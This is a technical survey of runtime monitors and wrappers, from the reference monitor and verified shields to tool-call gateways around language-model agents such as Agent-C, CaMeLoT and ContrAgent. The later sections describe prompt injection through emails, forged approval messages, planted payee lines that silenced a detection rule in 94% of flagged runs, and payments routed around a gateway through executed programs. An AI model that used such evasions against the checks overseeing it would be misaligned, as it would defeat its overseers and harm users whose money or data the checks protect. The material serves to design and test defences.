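In 1972, a panel advising the US Air Force studied how to protect classified data on computers shared by people with different clearances. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), the panel recommended building such computers around a *reference monitor*. This mechanism would check every access to information against a policy, protect itself from interference, and be small and simple enough to analyze and test completely. Despite its name, a reference monitor resembles a wrapper more than a runtime monitor, because it can refuse an access.

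*Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report for the US Defense Department, gives an early definition of "trusted computing base". It uses the term for an implementation of a reference monitor, and defines the base as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. A proof about these mechanisms covers the whole computer, because the policy holds whatever the other programs do. Nibaldi therefore advises designers to keep anything irrelevant to security out of the base. The definition used here is broader, because a wrong sensor reading can make a verdict false just as a software error can.

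Nibaldi also describes proofs that would justify the trust, showing that a formal specification upholds the policy, that a program implements the specification, and that the machine code implements the program. The Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria, required less. Its drafts had a class for products verified down to the source code, but the final version moved this idea to a speculative section. By Lipner's figures, only 4 of 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998 were in the highest remaining class, which required a verified design. He attributes the shortage of highly secure products largely to a lack of demand.

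### What the wrapper adds to the list

The hot-water tank illustrates each addition. A monitor without an assumption can confirm that the filter will be flushed only after the third open reading in a row, while one that assumes the shield's three-second rule reports "true" as soon as the valve opens. The table lists what each monitor needs, with a failure that could make the verdict wrong.

| What must be right | Without the assumption | With it | Example of a failure |
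|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's specification | yes | yes | the filter needs four seconds, not three |
| Monitor's code | yes | yes | a counter starts at 1 instead of 0 |
| Monitor's sensors | yes | yes | the valve switch is stuck at "open" |
| Monitor's platform | yes | yes | a memory fault changes a stored reading |
| Wrapper's specification | no | yes | somebody typed two seconds instead of three |
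| Environment model | no | yes | the inflow exceeds the bound, and the shield then permits everything |
| Synthesis or proof tool | no | yes | a solver bug makes the shield permit early closing |
| Generated code and compiler | no | yes | the compiler mistranslates a comparison |
| Labelling of states and actions | no | yes | the shield takes a newly opened valve for one that has been open for a while |
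| Clock and scheduler | no | yes | the shield runs twice per second, so three steps last 1.5 seconds |
| Actuator path | no | yes | a spring closes the valve although the command is still "open" |
| Complete mediation | no | yes | a technician closes the valve with a hand lever |

The last eight failures can mislead the monitor only if it uses the assumption. If the valve closes early, for whatever reason, a monitor without the assumption reads "closed" and keeps waiting. Using the assumption also requires the designer to translate the guarantee correctly into the monitor's terms, and the wrapper may have its own sensors, which can fail.

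Complete mediation is hard to maintain because operators often want a way around the wrapper. Early secure operating systems had the same problem. Nibaldi allows a "trusted subject" to break the policy in limited ways, for example to declassify an extract from a secret document, but asks for an additional proof of what it may do. Lipner reports that systems were unusable without such exceptions, but that the exceptions undermined the soundness of the mathematical model. If the tank's shield has a maintenance mode, the guarantee must describe what can happen in that mode, or the monitor must at least receive a signal when someone switches it on.

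### How the list depends on the wrapper

A shield depends on every item in the table. If the shield is preemptive, it also depends on the code that makes the agent choose from the permitted actions. A probabilistic shield also depends on the numbers in its model, such as the chance of a gust of wind. The code that ranks the permitted actions doesn't need to be trusted as long as a final check rejects forbidden ones, because any permitted action is safe. The appendix on the Orange Book in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes a similar separation, in which designers divide the trusted base itself into elements that are critical to protection and elements that aren't.

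If a monitor relies on a traditional Simplex architecture, users must also trust the baseline controller, the decision module, the switch between the controllers and the proof that the recoverable region is correct. The clock is especially important because one missed decision was enough to cause a collision in the braking example. With Black-Box Simplex, users don't have to trust the baseline controller, because the decision module checks every plan. But they must trust the code that predicts where a plan could lead, the memory that holds the stored plan and the mechanism that issues the plan's next command on time.

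ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, uses an architecture similar to Simplex. Baumeister and colleagues note that the standard also separates assured from unassured data. This separation lets an engineer see which of the decision module's inputs must be correct.

An edit automaton may need far fewer assumptions. If it controls every action of a program, its soundness holds for every input, so the environment model doesn't have to be trusted. Neither does the clock if the policy concerns only the order of actions. But the automaton's memory must be trusted. In the automated store, an enforcer that ran out of space and released an unpaid item early would break the payment policy. The automaton must also be able to carry out later the actions it has held back, and nothing after it, such as the second enforcer in the trolley example, may alter its output.

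### Checking a winning region

A shield's solver can be a large program, with optimisations that make mistakes hard to find. But nobody has to trust it, because a much simpler program can check its result. The solver produces a winning region and a list of permitted actions for each state in it. The checker needs to confirm three conditions:

1. The region contains the start state.
2. The region contains no unsafe state.
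3. For every state in the region, the shield permits at least one action, and every response to a permitted action that the model allows leads to another state in the region.

As in the Simplex proof, safety then follows by induction for as long as the environment follows its model. The argument doesn't depend on how the solver found the region, so it would hold even if somebody had guessed the region.

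The check catches the error if a faulty solver permits opening the tank's valve at 94 litres. In the worst case, the level then rises to 96, 98 and 100 litres before the valve may close. If the solver left any state on this path out of the region, the third condition fails. If it included them all, the region contains an unsafe state and the second condition fails.

The checker goes through the region only once. If the model counts whole litres, the level can change in two ways while the valve is closed and in three while it is open, so each state has at most five outcomes. The tank's game has 602 states, so the checker needs at most about 3,000 lookups. The solver's backward search is also fast, so the checker's advantage is that it is simpler. If the checker reads the same table that the shield uses at runtime, it also finds errors introduced when the solver wrote out the table.

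The check doesn't show that the region is as large as possible. A solver that omits half of the states that belong in it may still pass, and the shield will then block harmless actions. A solver can prove that it omitted none of them by giving each excluded state a whole number, with 0 for unsafe states. For every action in any other excluded state, the environment must have a response that leads to an excluded state with a lower number. The numbers can't decrease forever, so the environment can force a violation from every excluded state. The checker can verify the numbers in one more pass.

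Even if the check is perfect, the game itself must still be trusted. The checker takes the specification and the environment model as given, so it can't detect that the real inflow is 3 litres per second or that somebody typed the wrong number of seconds. The translation of both into a game needs its own check or proof.

### From a proof to machine code

The checker can't go through the states of a Simplex architecture one by one, because distances and speeds are real numbers. A theorem prover can establish the same kind of conditions for infinitely many states at once. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns such a proof into verified machine code for a wrapper, called a sandbox.

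Their example is a robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance *d*. It has a maximum speed *V*, and at most ε seconds pass between its decisions. The model lets the robot choose any speed up to *V* if *d* ≥ ε*V*, and otherwise requires it to stop. With *V* = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, ε*V* is 5.5 cm. The model also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, which is a reasonable simplification for a robot that needs only about 2.5 cm to stop.

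Bohrer and colleagues prove the model safe in KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and still holds after every control cycle. These requirements correspond to the three conditions for a winning region.

A feature of KeYmaera X called ModelPlex then derives two formulas that the sandbox can evaluate at runtime. Leaving out some bookkeeping about constants and timers, the formula for control decisions is

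v⁺ = 0 ∨ (d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V),

where *v*⁺ is the speed that the unverified controller proposes. If the formula is false, the sandbox stops the robot. ModelPlex proves that every decision that passes is one the model permits. The part of KeYmaera X that searches for the formula doesn't need to be trusted, because the prover's small core checks each step of the resulting proof. The principle is the same as with the solver and the checker.

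The formula for the environment is

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺),

where *t*⁺ is the time since the last decision and *d*⁺ is the newly measured distance. It requires the robot to be far enough away that it can't reach the obstacle before its next decision is due. If an obstacle moves towards the robot too quickly, or the cycle takes too long, the formula becomes false. The sandbox then leaves its control loop and reports a violation, after which the proof promises nothing. A monitor downstream could use this report as its signal to stop relying on the guarantee.

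The remaining steps turn these formulas into machine code. The sandbox replaces real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers, and Bohrer and colleagues prove that whatever is true of the intervals is true of the real numbers inside them. If the intervals are too wide to determine whether a control decision is safe, the sandbox stops the robot. The program is in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct.

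| Item | What VeriPhy provides | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper's specification | a formal statement of the requirement | that it is the right requirement |
| Environment model | a check in every cycle | any unverified recovery after the check fails |
| Proof tool | a second, verified program that rechecks the proof | two other provers' cores (about 12,000 lines), translations between them, a parser and an arithmetic solver |
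| Generated code and compiler | proofs down to the machine code | the assumptions of the compiler's proof |
| Clock and scheduler | a check that each cycle is short enough | the clock |
| Sensors and actuators | about 150 lines specifying all external functions | the drivers and the hardware |
| Protection of the wrapper | nothing | that the unverified controller can't change the sandbox's memory |

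The second proof check is fast. The proofs have on the order of 200,000 steps, and rechecking the one for the robot took 6.5 seconds. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes follow-up work that replaces the logical foundation with one based on games, which makes the method more robust and supports a wider range of models.

In tests on a real robot, Bohrer and colleagues used a faulty controller that accelerated to full speed near an obstacle. The sandbox intervened about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly spent reading the distance sensor. The proof assumes exact readings, but the sensor can be off by 3 cm and detects obstacles about 94% of the time. For this robot, an undetected obstacle is surely more likely to cause a collision than a compiler error. A monitor that relies on the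 sandbox also depends on this sensor, regardless of how much of the system between the sensor and the motor has been proved correct.

Other tools cover parts of the same route. High-Assurance SPIRAL also translates ModelPlex's formulas into machine code, but Bohrer and colleagues point out that its verification leaves out the change from real numbers to machine arithmetic. *From Timed Automata to Go* generates Go programs from verified models with clocks and adds runtime monitoring for systems that also contain older, unverified parts.

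### Checking the monitor's own code

The monitor was on the list before the wrapper, and it can contain errors too. Cimatti and colleagues generate their monitors with an extension of nuXmv, a model checker, and can then use nuXmv to verify the result. For a property φ, the checker can examine two statements about every possible trace:

(the verdict is eventually true) → φ
(the verdict is eventually false) → ¬φ

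For a monitor with an assumption, these statements apply to the traces that the assumption allows. Further formulas express that a conclusive verdict never returns to "unknown" and that verdicts after a reset are correct. Checking the formulas covers untested traces, but only for the symbolic version of the monitor. Users can also export a monitor as ordinary program code. Cimatti and colleagues tested this version by comparing its outputs with the symbolic monitor's on many properties and random traces, but such tests could miss an error in the exported code.

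The model check could also miss errors in the translation from LTL into automata, because the monitors use the same translation that nuXmv uses for model checking. If that translation handled "until" incorrectly, the generator could build a wrong monitor and the checker could accept it. A second model checker with a separately written translation would provide better evidence.

Baumeister and colleagues describe a toolkit that validates the translation of specifications from Lola, the stream-based language for monitors, into Rust code. It complements their own method, which looks for errors in the specification itself. If the person writing a specification mixed up the fuel used and the fuel left, a faithful translation would still give the wrong answer.

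### When the wrapper and the monitor fail together

A longer list gives more opportunities for failure, but the assumption can also cost the monitor its independence. Suppose a shield fails to prevent an overflow in 1 of 1,000 runs. A monitor without an assumption uses a separate float switch and misses 1 overflow in 100. An overflow then goes unnoticed in

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of all runs. A monitor that assumes the shield works reports "no overflow" before the tank has received any water. If its readings never contradict the assumption, it misses every overflow, so the rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times as high.

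There are many cases in between, and the monitor's miss rate depends heavily on what it shares with the shield. The figures here are invented. A monitor without the assumption might share the shield's level sensor, and a stuck sensor might cause a tenth of the shield's failures. If the monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest, it misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of the failures. A monitor with the assumption might notice half of the failures, because its readings contradict the environment model, and report out-of-model (×).

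| Monitor | Share of shield failures it misses | Unnoticed failures in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption, separate sensor | 1% | 1 |
| No assumption, shared sensor | 10.9% | about 11 |
| Assumption, × reveals half of the failures | 50% | 50 |
| Assumption, nothing reveals the failures | 100% | 100 |

The multiplication in the first row is valid only if the 1% describes runs in which the shield has failed. Tests under normal conditions don't provide this figure. When a verified shield fails, the cause is probably an error in its environment model. If the bound on the inflow is wrong, for example, the shield will fail whenever the water pressure is high. It might work for a year and then fail every day for a week. If high pressure also disturbs the float switch, the monitor will do worse in that week than it ever did in testing.

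Shared models are easy to overlook. If a designer builds the monitor's assumption from the shield's game, both components use the same bound on the inflow, so one wrong number can make both fail at once. Proof tools can have the same problem. VeriPhy's second proof check protects against an error in either prover, since a false proof would have to pass both. But both provers check the proof of the same model, so the second check can't detect that the robot's brakes are weaker than modeled.

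### Was the wrapper trusted already?

A designer might reply that adding the assumption changes nothing, because the system already relied on the wrapper. We can test this by comparing what happens when the wrapper fails, with and without the assumption in the monitor. If nobody is worse off with the assumption, the designer is right.

In the braking example, a monitor that detects the baseline controller taking over can immediately report that the vehicle will stop within three seconds. If the brakes are too weak, that verdict is wrong and the vehicle hits the obstacle. But when the verdict is only logged, the assumption adds almost no risk, because the vehicle would have hit the obstacle anyway.

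Suppose the same verdict also unlocks a gate that lets pedestrians cross in front of the vehicle. If the brakes are too weak, the early verdict lets people walk into the vehicle's path. A monitor without the assumption would have kept the gate locked until the vehicle had stopped. Previously, the system relied on the wrapper only to protect the vehicle from the obstacle. With the assumption, the pedestrians' safety depends on the wrapper too.

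The reply also fails if the monitor is there to catch the wrapper's failures. An engineer who used a figure of 1 unnoticed overflow in 100,000 runs was relying on both the shield to prevent overflows and the monitor to detect them, and the assumption removes the monitor's check. Losing that check matters less if the monitor could never have reported an overflow in time to prevent damage, though even after a late report the operators would have known to inspect the shield.

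A monitor may rely on a part of the wrapper that is less trustworthy than the wrapper as a whole. The tank's three-second rule only protects the valve from wear, so its designers may have accepted weaker evidence for it than for the limit on the water level. For instance, they might have skipped testing how the valve behaves after a power cut, since the worst outcome was a worn part. If the tank supplies a hospital and the monitor uses the rule to certify that the filter is clean, that gap can put patients at risk. The designers then have to verify the rule as carefully as the monitor's verdict requires, or let the monitor wait for the third reading.

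## Can wrappers around language-model agents supply such assumptions?

A language-model agent acts by making *tool calls*. The model writes a function's name and arguments, such as `send_money(payee, amount)`, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. Nobody has verified the model, but developers can place a *gateway* in the software to check each call before it runs. A monitor can use some of a gateway's guarantees as assumptions, as it can with any other wrapper. These guarantees cover the order, arguments and permissions of the calls, but not whether the text behind a call is true.

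### Which wrapper a gateway resembles

The simplest gateway ends the session at the first forbidden call, like a truncation automaton. Others refuse the call and let the agent continue, like a suppression automaton, usually returning an error message so that the agent can try something else. A third kind uses *constrained generation* to intervene while the model is still writing. A language model produces text in small pieces, sampling each from a probability distribution, and constrained generation excludes pieces that would break a rule. The agent can then complete only permitted calls, much as a preemptive shield offers only permitted actions.

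A Simplex architecture has no close counterpart here, because there is rarely a verified program that could take over and finish a conversation about a lost parcel. A gateway often doesn't need such a fallback, because refusing a call is usually safe. Blocking a payment leaves a bill unpaid, whereas a vehicle keeps moving after a wrapper blocks a command. This reasoning applies only to rules that forbid something, because doing nothing can violate a rule that requires an action, such as closing every file the agent opens.

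### Checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a gateway called Agent-C. It keeps a trace in which each event contains a tool's name, its arguments, its result and selected facts from the databases behind the tools. Developers write rules about this trace with five predicates:

- *Forall*: every call to a certain tool satisfies a condition.
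- *Exists*: at least one call does.
- *Before*: a call to one tool requires an earlier call to another.
- *After*: a call to one tool requires a later call to another.
- *Seq*: calls to both tools occur, in a given order.

The conditions can compare the two calls, and rules can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". In a simulated online shop, for example, the agent may read an order only if it has already looked up a customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and that customer owns the order.

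Agent-C checks a call in the following steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model writes another.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the facts that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
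4. A solver determines whether the formula can be satisfied, which means that the trace still has some continuation that obeys the rules. If it does, the call runs.
5. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

Steps 1 and 5 require access to the probabilities the model uses to choose its text. Commercial providers don't expose all of these, so with their models Agent-C waits for a complete call and prompts the model again if the call fails. In both versions, a call runs only if the solver confirms that a continuation exists. A solver timeout can therefore cause an unnecessary refusal, but not a violation.

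Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied with the rules before a call, it still complies afterwards. "Complies" means only that some continuation satisfies the rules, so a monitor's verdict isn't yet "false". A shield's winning region guarantees more, because from there the system can keep to the specification however the environment responds.

The difference matters for *After* rules but not for *Before* and *Forall* rules, where an agent that has complied so far can stop making calls and still comply. For example, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because a call to close it could follow, but the agent may then end the session without closing it. Agent-C marks such a session as ended in error, and a second theorem guarantees full compliance only for sessions without this mark. A monitor may therefore assume a *Before* rule from the first call onwards, but an *After* rule only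 once the session has ended without error.

The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. The shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. If an employee corrects the recorded payment method between Agent-C's check and the refund, the money can go to the wrong account even though the check passed.

### How well Agent-C worked

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. For each business, they added 17 tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules, for instance by demanding a refund to a different account. The table gives the results for the shop.

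| Model | Gateway | Ordinary tasks without a violation | Ordinary tasks completed without a violation | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

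The theorem predicts the figures of 100% if the rules express the shop's policy correctly, so these figures mainly confirm that the software works. The last column is more informative, because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful actions by hand for each attack. It suggests that the rules covered what mattered in these scenarios, although there were only 17 scenarios. The gateway also slowed the agent. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a gateway.

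### Checking a whole plan

A gateway that checks one call at a time can't ensure that the agent will finish what it starts. CaMeLoT, a system built on Google DeepMind's CaMeL, instead checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL is a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. In CaMeL, one model receives only trusted input and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts data from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

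*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates this program into a finite-state model and uses the model checker nuXmv to check temporal rules on every path through it. In the model, every condition can be true or false and every loop can run any number of times. CaMeLoT may therefore reject a safe plan, but it won't miss a violation by assuming the program takes the wrong branch. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it, and the planning model uses a description of that path to repair the plan.

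This method can prove liveness properties of a plan, such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it eventually resolves or escalates it". But CaMeL still checks each call at runtime and may block one in a plan that CaMeLoT has accepted. If it blocks the call that resolves the ticket, the ticket stays open. CaMeLoT also treats the tools as black boxes, so it can't determine whether a call will succeed. It reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies examined, and most of the others depend on information available only at runtime.

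An accepted plan could give a monitor a stronger assumption than the rules alone. If no payment remains in the plan, the monitor can immediately report that no further payment will occur. The finite-state model could serve as the transition system *K*, but the monitor would need a new *K* for each plan and after each repair.

### Separating the agent's failures from the environment's

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a gateway whose rules each have two parts. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisations from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must then do, such as issue refunds only within the authorised limit. ContrAgent tracks both parts with finite automata, intervenes at the first event that makes a violation of either part permanent, and reports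 which part failed. A downstream monitor could use a report of a failed assumption as it would a departure signal from a shield.

Xiao and colleagues prove that if a safety guarantee's assumption holds, checking the trace event by event finds a violation exactly when checking the complete trace does. The result doesn't extend to liveness properties such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation". ContrAgent reminds the agent of such obligations at the end of the session and reports a failure if the agent doesn't fulfil them.

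The software can also detect a violation later than is theoretically possible. It simplifies the rule after each event and reports a violation only when the rule reduces to "false". Suppose a contract requires a refund after every accepted complaint and forbids refunds once a case is closed. If the agent accepts a complaint and then closes the case without a refund, a violation is inevitable. But the software may not reduce the remaining rule, "a refund eventually, and no refund ever", to "false", so it may let the agent close the case.

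In live tests on seven simulated services, such as a bank and a library, ContrAgent was almost as safe as using a second language model to judge every call, and it blocked far fewer legitimate tasks.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without instructions about the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
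| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the safety of the prompted agent fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, because its check doesn't depend on the model. On 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, however, the rules detected only about 75%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in the rules. (Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.)

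The three systems differ in what their proofs establish and on what conditions:

| System | When it checks | What the proof establishes | What must also hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | before each call | every call leaves some way to comply | nothing else changes the tools' data |
| CaMeLoT | before the first call | every path through the plan's model obeys the rules | the model includes everything relevant the plan can do |
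| ContrAgent | at each event, or on a recorded trace | both ways of checking find the same violations of a safety guarantee | the contract's assumption holds and the agent software reports events correctly |

### What recorded attacks reveal about the rules

All three systems support rules that require approval before a risky action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such rules separate attacks from normal work by applying five general rules to recorded traces, without running an agent. The rules require earlier approval for actions that delete something, disable a protection, move money, send data out or change a device's settings.

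The first set of traces comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The rules raised an alarm in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%), but also in 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The second set, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which harmless-looking calls add up to a harmful result. The rules detected the harmful final step in 347 of them (71.8%). Three monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, found the same 347, so the missed cases are unlikely to result from a software error.

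The study doesn't report what share of alarms would be genuine, which depends on how common attacks are. If 1 run in 100 were a successful attack and the rest were benign, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 genuine alarms and 2,900 false ones, so about 2.4% of the alarms would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules can help select runs for human review but aren't precise enough to block calls.

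The main reason is that the traces contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo the user writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so a rule that requires approval before a payment raises an alarm at every payment. In τ-bench, however, the user takes part throughout, and in 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded conversations the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

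A more specific rule for AgentDojo's bank flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account records. This reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of benign runs, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70%. The program that identified known payees accepted any text formatted like an account record. When Kekatos and colleagues added one such line, naming the attacker as a payee, to each flagged run, the alarm disappeared in 94% of them. For a similar rule about email recipients, the alarm disappeared in 99%.

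They fixed this by accepting a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The two versions of the rule had performed identically on the original traces, so only a test with an attacker could distinguish them. The new version still fails if the attacker can forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it.

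### A payment that needs an approval

Suppose a gateway guarantees that no payment occurs before an approval event:

(¬pay) W approve

A monitor reads a numbered log of approvals and executed payments. Under this guarantee, it can draw some conclusions about their order.

| Log | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|
| empty | the next event isn't a payment |
| entry 1 lost, entry 2 is "pay" | entry 1 was "approve" |
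| entry 1 is "pay" | the log contradicts the guarantee (×) |
| "approve" | a payment may or may not follow |
| "approve, pay, pay" | the approval came before both payments, but may have been for only one of them |

The second row shows what the monitor gains from the assumption, since without it a lost entry could have been anything. The last row shows that the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a single approval satisfies it permanently, even if the user approved €20 for a taxi and the agent then pays €2,000 to a stranger.

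A stricter rule could require each payment to have an earlier approval with the same payee and amount. Agent-C's *Before* can express this, but one approval could still justify several identical payments, so the gateway must also check that no earlier payment has used the approval. A monitor that assumes both conditions hold could infer from a €20 payment to the taxi company that an approval event for exactly that payment came earlier.

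The monitor still couldn't infer that the user had agreed. In one run, the user might read the payment details and confirm them. In another, the agent might read an email that says "the user has already approved this" and record an approval. Both runs produce the log "approve, pay" and satisfy the gateway's guarantee. Since the monitor receives only the log, its verdict on "the user agreed to the payment" must be "unknown".

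What an approval event is worth depends on how it got into the log:

| Source of the event | What the event establishes |
|---|---|
| the agent calls a tool that records an approval | the agent reported an approval |
| the plan calls a tool that requests an approval | the agent asked for an approval |
| the word "approved" appears in an email or on a web page | somebody wrote the word |
| a separate service checks the user's login and records the payee and amount | somebody with the user's login confirmed this payment |

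The first two cases occur in the systems described above. For tasks that need the user's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval in the trace. One of CaMeLoT's rules is described as "human approval before strong action", but its formula requires only that the agent has requested approval. In the example of a safe plan, the agent requests approval and in the next step isolates a computer from the network, without using the answer. This is harmless if the request tool waits for approval, but if the tool returns immediately, the agent can isolate the computer even though the person refuses.

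A monitor can infer more only if the approval comes from a service that the agent can't operate. The designer must then also trust that service, its login procedure and the link between its record of the approval and the payment. Even then, the user may have been deceived about what the payment was for.

### What a gateway can and can't guarantee

A gateway can guarantee three kinds of fact if every relevant call passes through it. It can enforce the sequence of calls, such as looking up the customer before reading an order. It can restrict arguments, for example by capping refunds at €42 or allowing them only to the original payment method. It can enforce permissions, such as letting only managers cancel an order, provided the system that identifies the caller is correct.

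Wrappers mostly cannot supply assumptions about the meaning of text. Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models and found that ContrAgent's rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks the rules missed, the agent made no malicious call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, while others made it give the user a false answer. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call with arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

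How much a gateway misses for this reason is less clear. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe agent records, and detected only 24% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the misses to harm that lies in the content of the text. Xiao and colleagues detected 87% of the unsafe records with rules based on R-Judge's own list of risks, and some of these rules can match patterns in text. Better rules can evidently detect many more unsafe records, but rules written for one benchmark may do worse elsewhere.

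A gateway also can't guarantee anything about effects that bypass it. If the agent has a tool for running programs, the gateway may intercept only the call `run("report.py")`, while the program connects to a bank and makes a payment. The log then contains no payment, and a monitor that assumes all payments appear there will wrongly report that none occurred. Effects can also bypass the gateway through the agent's long-term memory, because a document the agent reads today may influence what it does weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another.

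The designer can close the first of these gaps by running the program in an environment without network access and letting it make payments only through the gateway. The monitor's assumption then depends on that isolation too.
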